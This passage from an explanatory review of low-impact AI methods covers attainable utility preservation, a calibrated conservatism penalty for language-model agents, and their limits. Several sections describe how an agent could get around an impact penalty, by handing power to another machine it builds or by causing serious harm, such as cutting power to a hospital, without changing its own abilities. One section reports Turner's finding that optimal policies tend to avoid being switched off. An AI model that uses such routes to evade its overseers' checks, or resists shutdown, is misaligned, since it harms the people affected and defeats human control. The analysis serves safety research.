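A second theorem allows for errors in what the agent has learned. Suppose the task score lies between −1 and 1, the five weights are 80, 60, 40, 30 and 1, and the smallest impact that counts is 0.1. The probability of failure is then at most about 1.04 times the planning error plus four times the largest error in the learned objective. To keep this limit below 10 per cent with perfect planning, the learned objective must be accurate to within 0.024 in every situation, on a scale from −211 to 121. That is about one part in 14,000, and nobody could check it for a real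 system. Nayebi also extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents, with a limit that again depends on the planning and learning errors.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies a penalty of the same form to language-model agents. Several smaller language models score each possible action, and the penalty adds up how far their scores differ from those for a cautious default action. The designer sets an acceptable rate of harm instead of choosing the weight μ, which rises after a harmful step and falls after a harmless one.

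The average loss per step provably ends up no higher than the chosen rate if the default action is harmless, every other action receives some penalty, and the agent finds out after each step whether it caused harm. The guarantee takes effect slowly. Suppose a weight of 1 is enough to make the agent always choose the default, the weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. With a target of 5 per cent, the guarantee still allows a rate of 16 per cent after 100 steps.

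The tests included two text adventure games, in which a model played ten runs of 100 steps each. In one game, a penalty with a target of 10 per cent reduced the rate of ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 per cent, while the average reward fell from 54 to 49. In the other, the rate fell from 30 to 8.2 per cent and the agent kept 76 per cent of its reward. In a separate coding test, weaker models kept the rate of deliberately flawed code close to the chosen target.

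In the games, a language model counted the violations for each action, and the action with the fewest became the default, so the safest option was already identified for the method. The scores also measured honesty, fairness and similar qualities, so the penalty has Turner's form but no longer measures what the agent can do.

Overman and Bayati also compared their adjustable μ with a fixed one on a grid where animals are common in summer and rare in winter. In the two 70-step examples they describe in detail, the adjustable μ caused less harm in summer (61 against 88) but more in winter (55 against 19), so total harm was slightly higher. They argue that the winter result is acceptable because the agent explored more while harm was less serious. They acknowledge that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Raising μ after a catastrophe would be too late, and preventing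 catastrophes was the original reason for wanting a low-impact agent.

### Power held by another machine

Attainable utility preservation measures what *the agent* could achieve, so the agent may be able to avoid the penalty by giving power to something else. Suppose the agent could achieve each of three auxiliary goals with a value of 0.5. If it builds a powerful machine that obeys it, the values might rise to 0.9, for a total penalty of 1.2. If the machine instead takes all the resources for itself, the values might fall to 0.1, and the penalty is again 1.2. An intermediate machine would pursue the agent's task without any restriction but leave each value at 0.5, so building it has no penalty.

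Armstrong's argument about rollouts involves a machine that adjusts the agent's success at each auxiliary goal. This machine, too, would only have to match the values closely enough for the task reward to outweigh the penalty.

A designer could also count the abilities of every machine the agent builds, but would have to define what counts as building one. For example, the agent might persuade a company to build the machine, or change a few lines in an existing program. A penalty on changes to features of the world, such as air pressure or the number of people alive, doesn't depend on who holds the power, but someone has to choose the features. Nayebi's approach requires any agents the first agent creates to obey the off switch too. That would reduce the danger from a second machine if the first agent has learned to predict the machine's behavior correctly.

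In his thesis, Turner writes that he does not present an approach that reliably prevents AI systems from seeking power. He also proves that, in a range of situations, most reward functions have optimal policies that keep options open and avoid being switched off. This makes it sensible to penalise gains in power, but it also means that a capable agent will often have a reason to look for a way around the penalty.

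### Harm that leaves every option open

A very capable agent can do serious damage without changing its own abilities much. Suppose an agent runs a city's electricity supply and can restore power in one step. If it cuts off a hospital, most auxiliary goals take one step longer to achieve, and with a discount factor of 0.99, each of these goals loses 1 per cent of its value. Patients may die, but only goals that involve those patients lose much more. If one goal in a thousand involves them, and all goals have similar values, the scaled penalty is about 0.011.

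This happens because the agent's abilities are used as a proxy for those of the people around it. The two are similar when the agent is about as capable as a person, but they diverge as the agent gets better at repairing damage that people can't.

Turner's reply to the bucket example applies here too. The method is meant to prevent an agent from taking control away from people. The agent would have to gain power first, and that gain counts as a change. But the stepwise baseline counts only the power gained in the present step. If people have already put the agent in charge of the electricity, it can do the damage without gaining any more power. Measuring people's abilities directly would be closer to what matters, but the agent would need a model of what people can do, and someone would have to decide whose goals to include.

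### Abilities in the distant future

To calculate the penalty, the agent must estimate how well it could pursue goals it has never pursued, over the whole period that matters. In the crate test, Turner and colleagues got the best results with a discount of about 0.996 per step, which halves the weight of a reward 173 steps away. With much lower values, the agent received a large penalty just for moving, because its abilities depended mostly on its immediate surroundings. With values closer to 1, it needed more experience to learn what it could achieve.

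Small errors also matter more as the agent looks further ahead. If a goal's reward is at most 1 per step, its value can be as high as 250 with a discount of 0.996, and 100,000 with a discount of 0.99999. A 1 per cent error in estimating that value can be as large as 2.5 in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Delaying a goal by one step changes its value by at most 1, so the error could easily hide that change. The agent could still detect the permanent loss of a goal, but only if it foresaw that loss. An agent in 1930 could have estimated very accurately how refrigerators would affect its ability to store food, and still have missed that the chemicals in them would damage the ozone layer.
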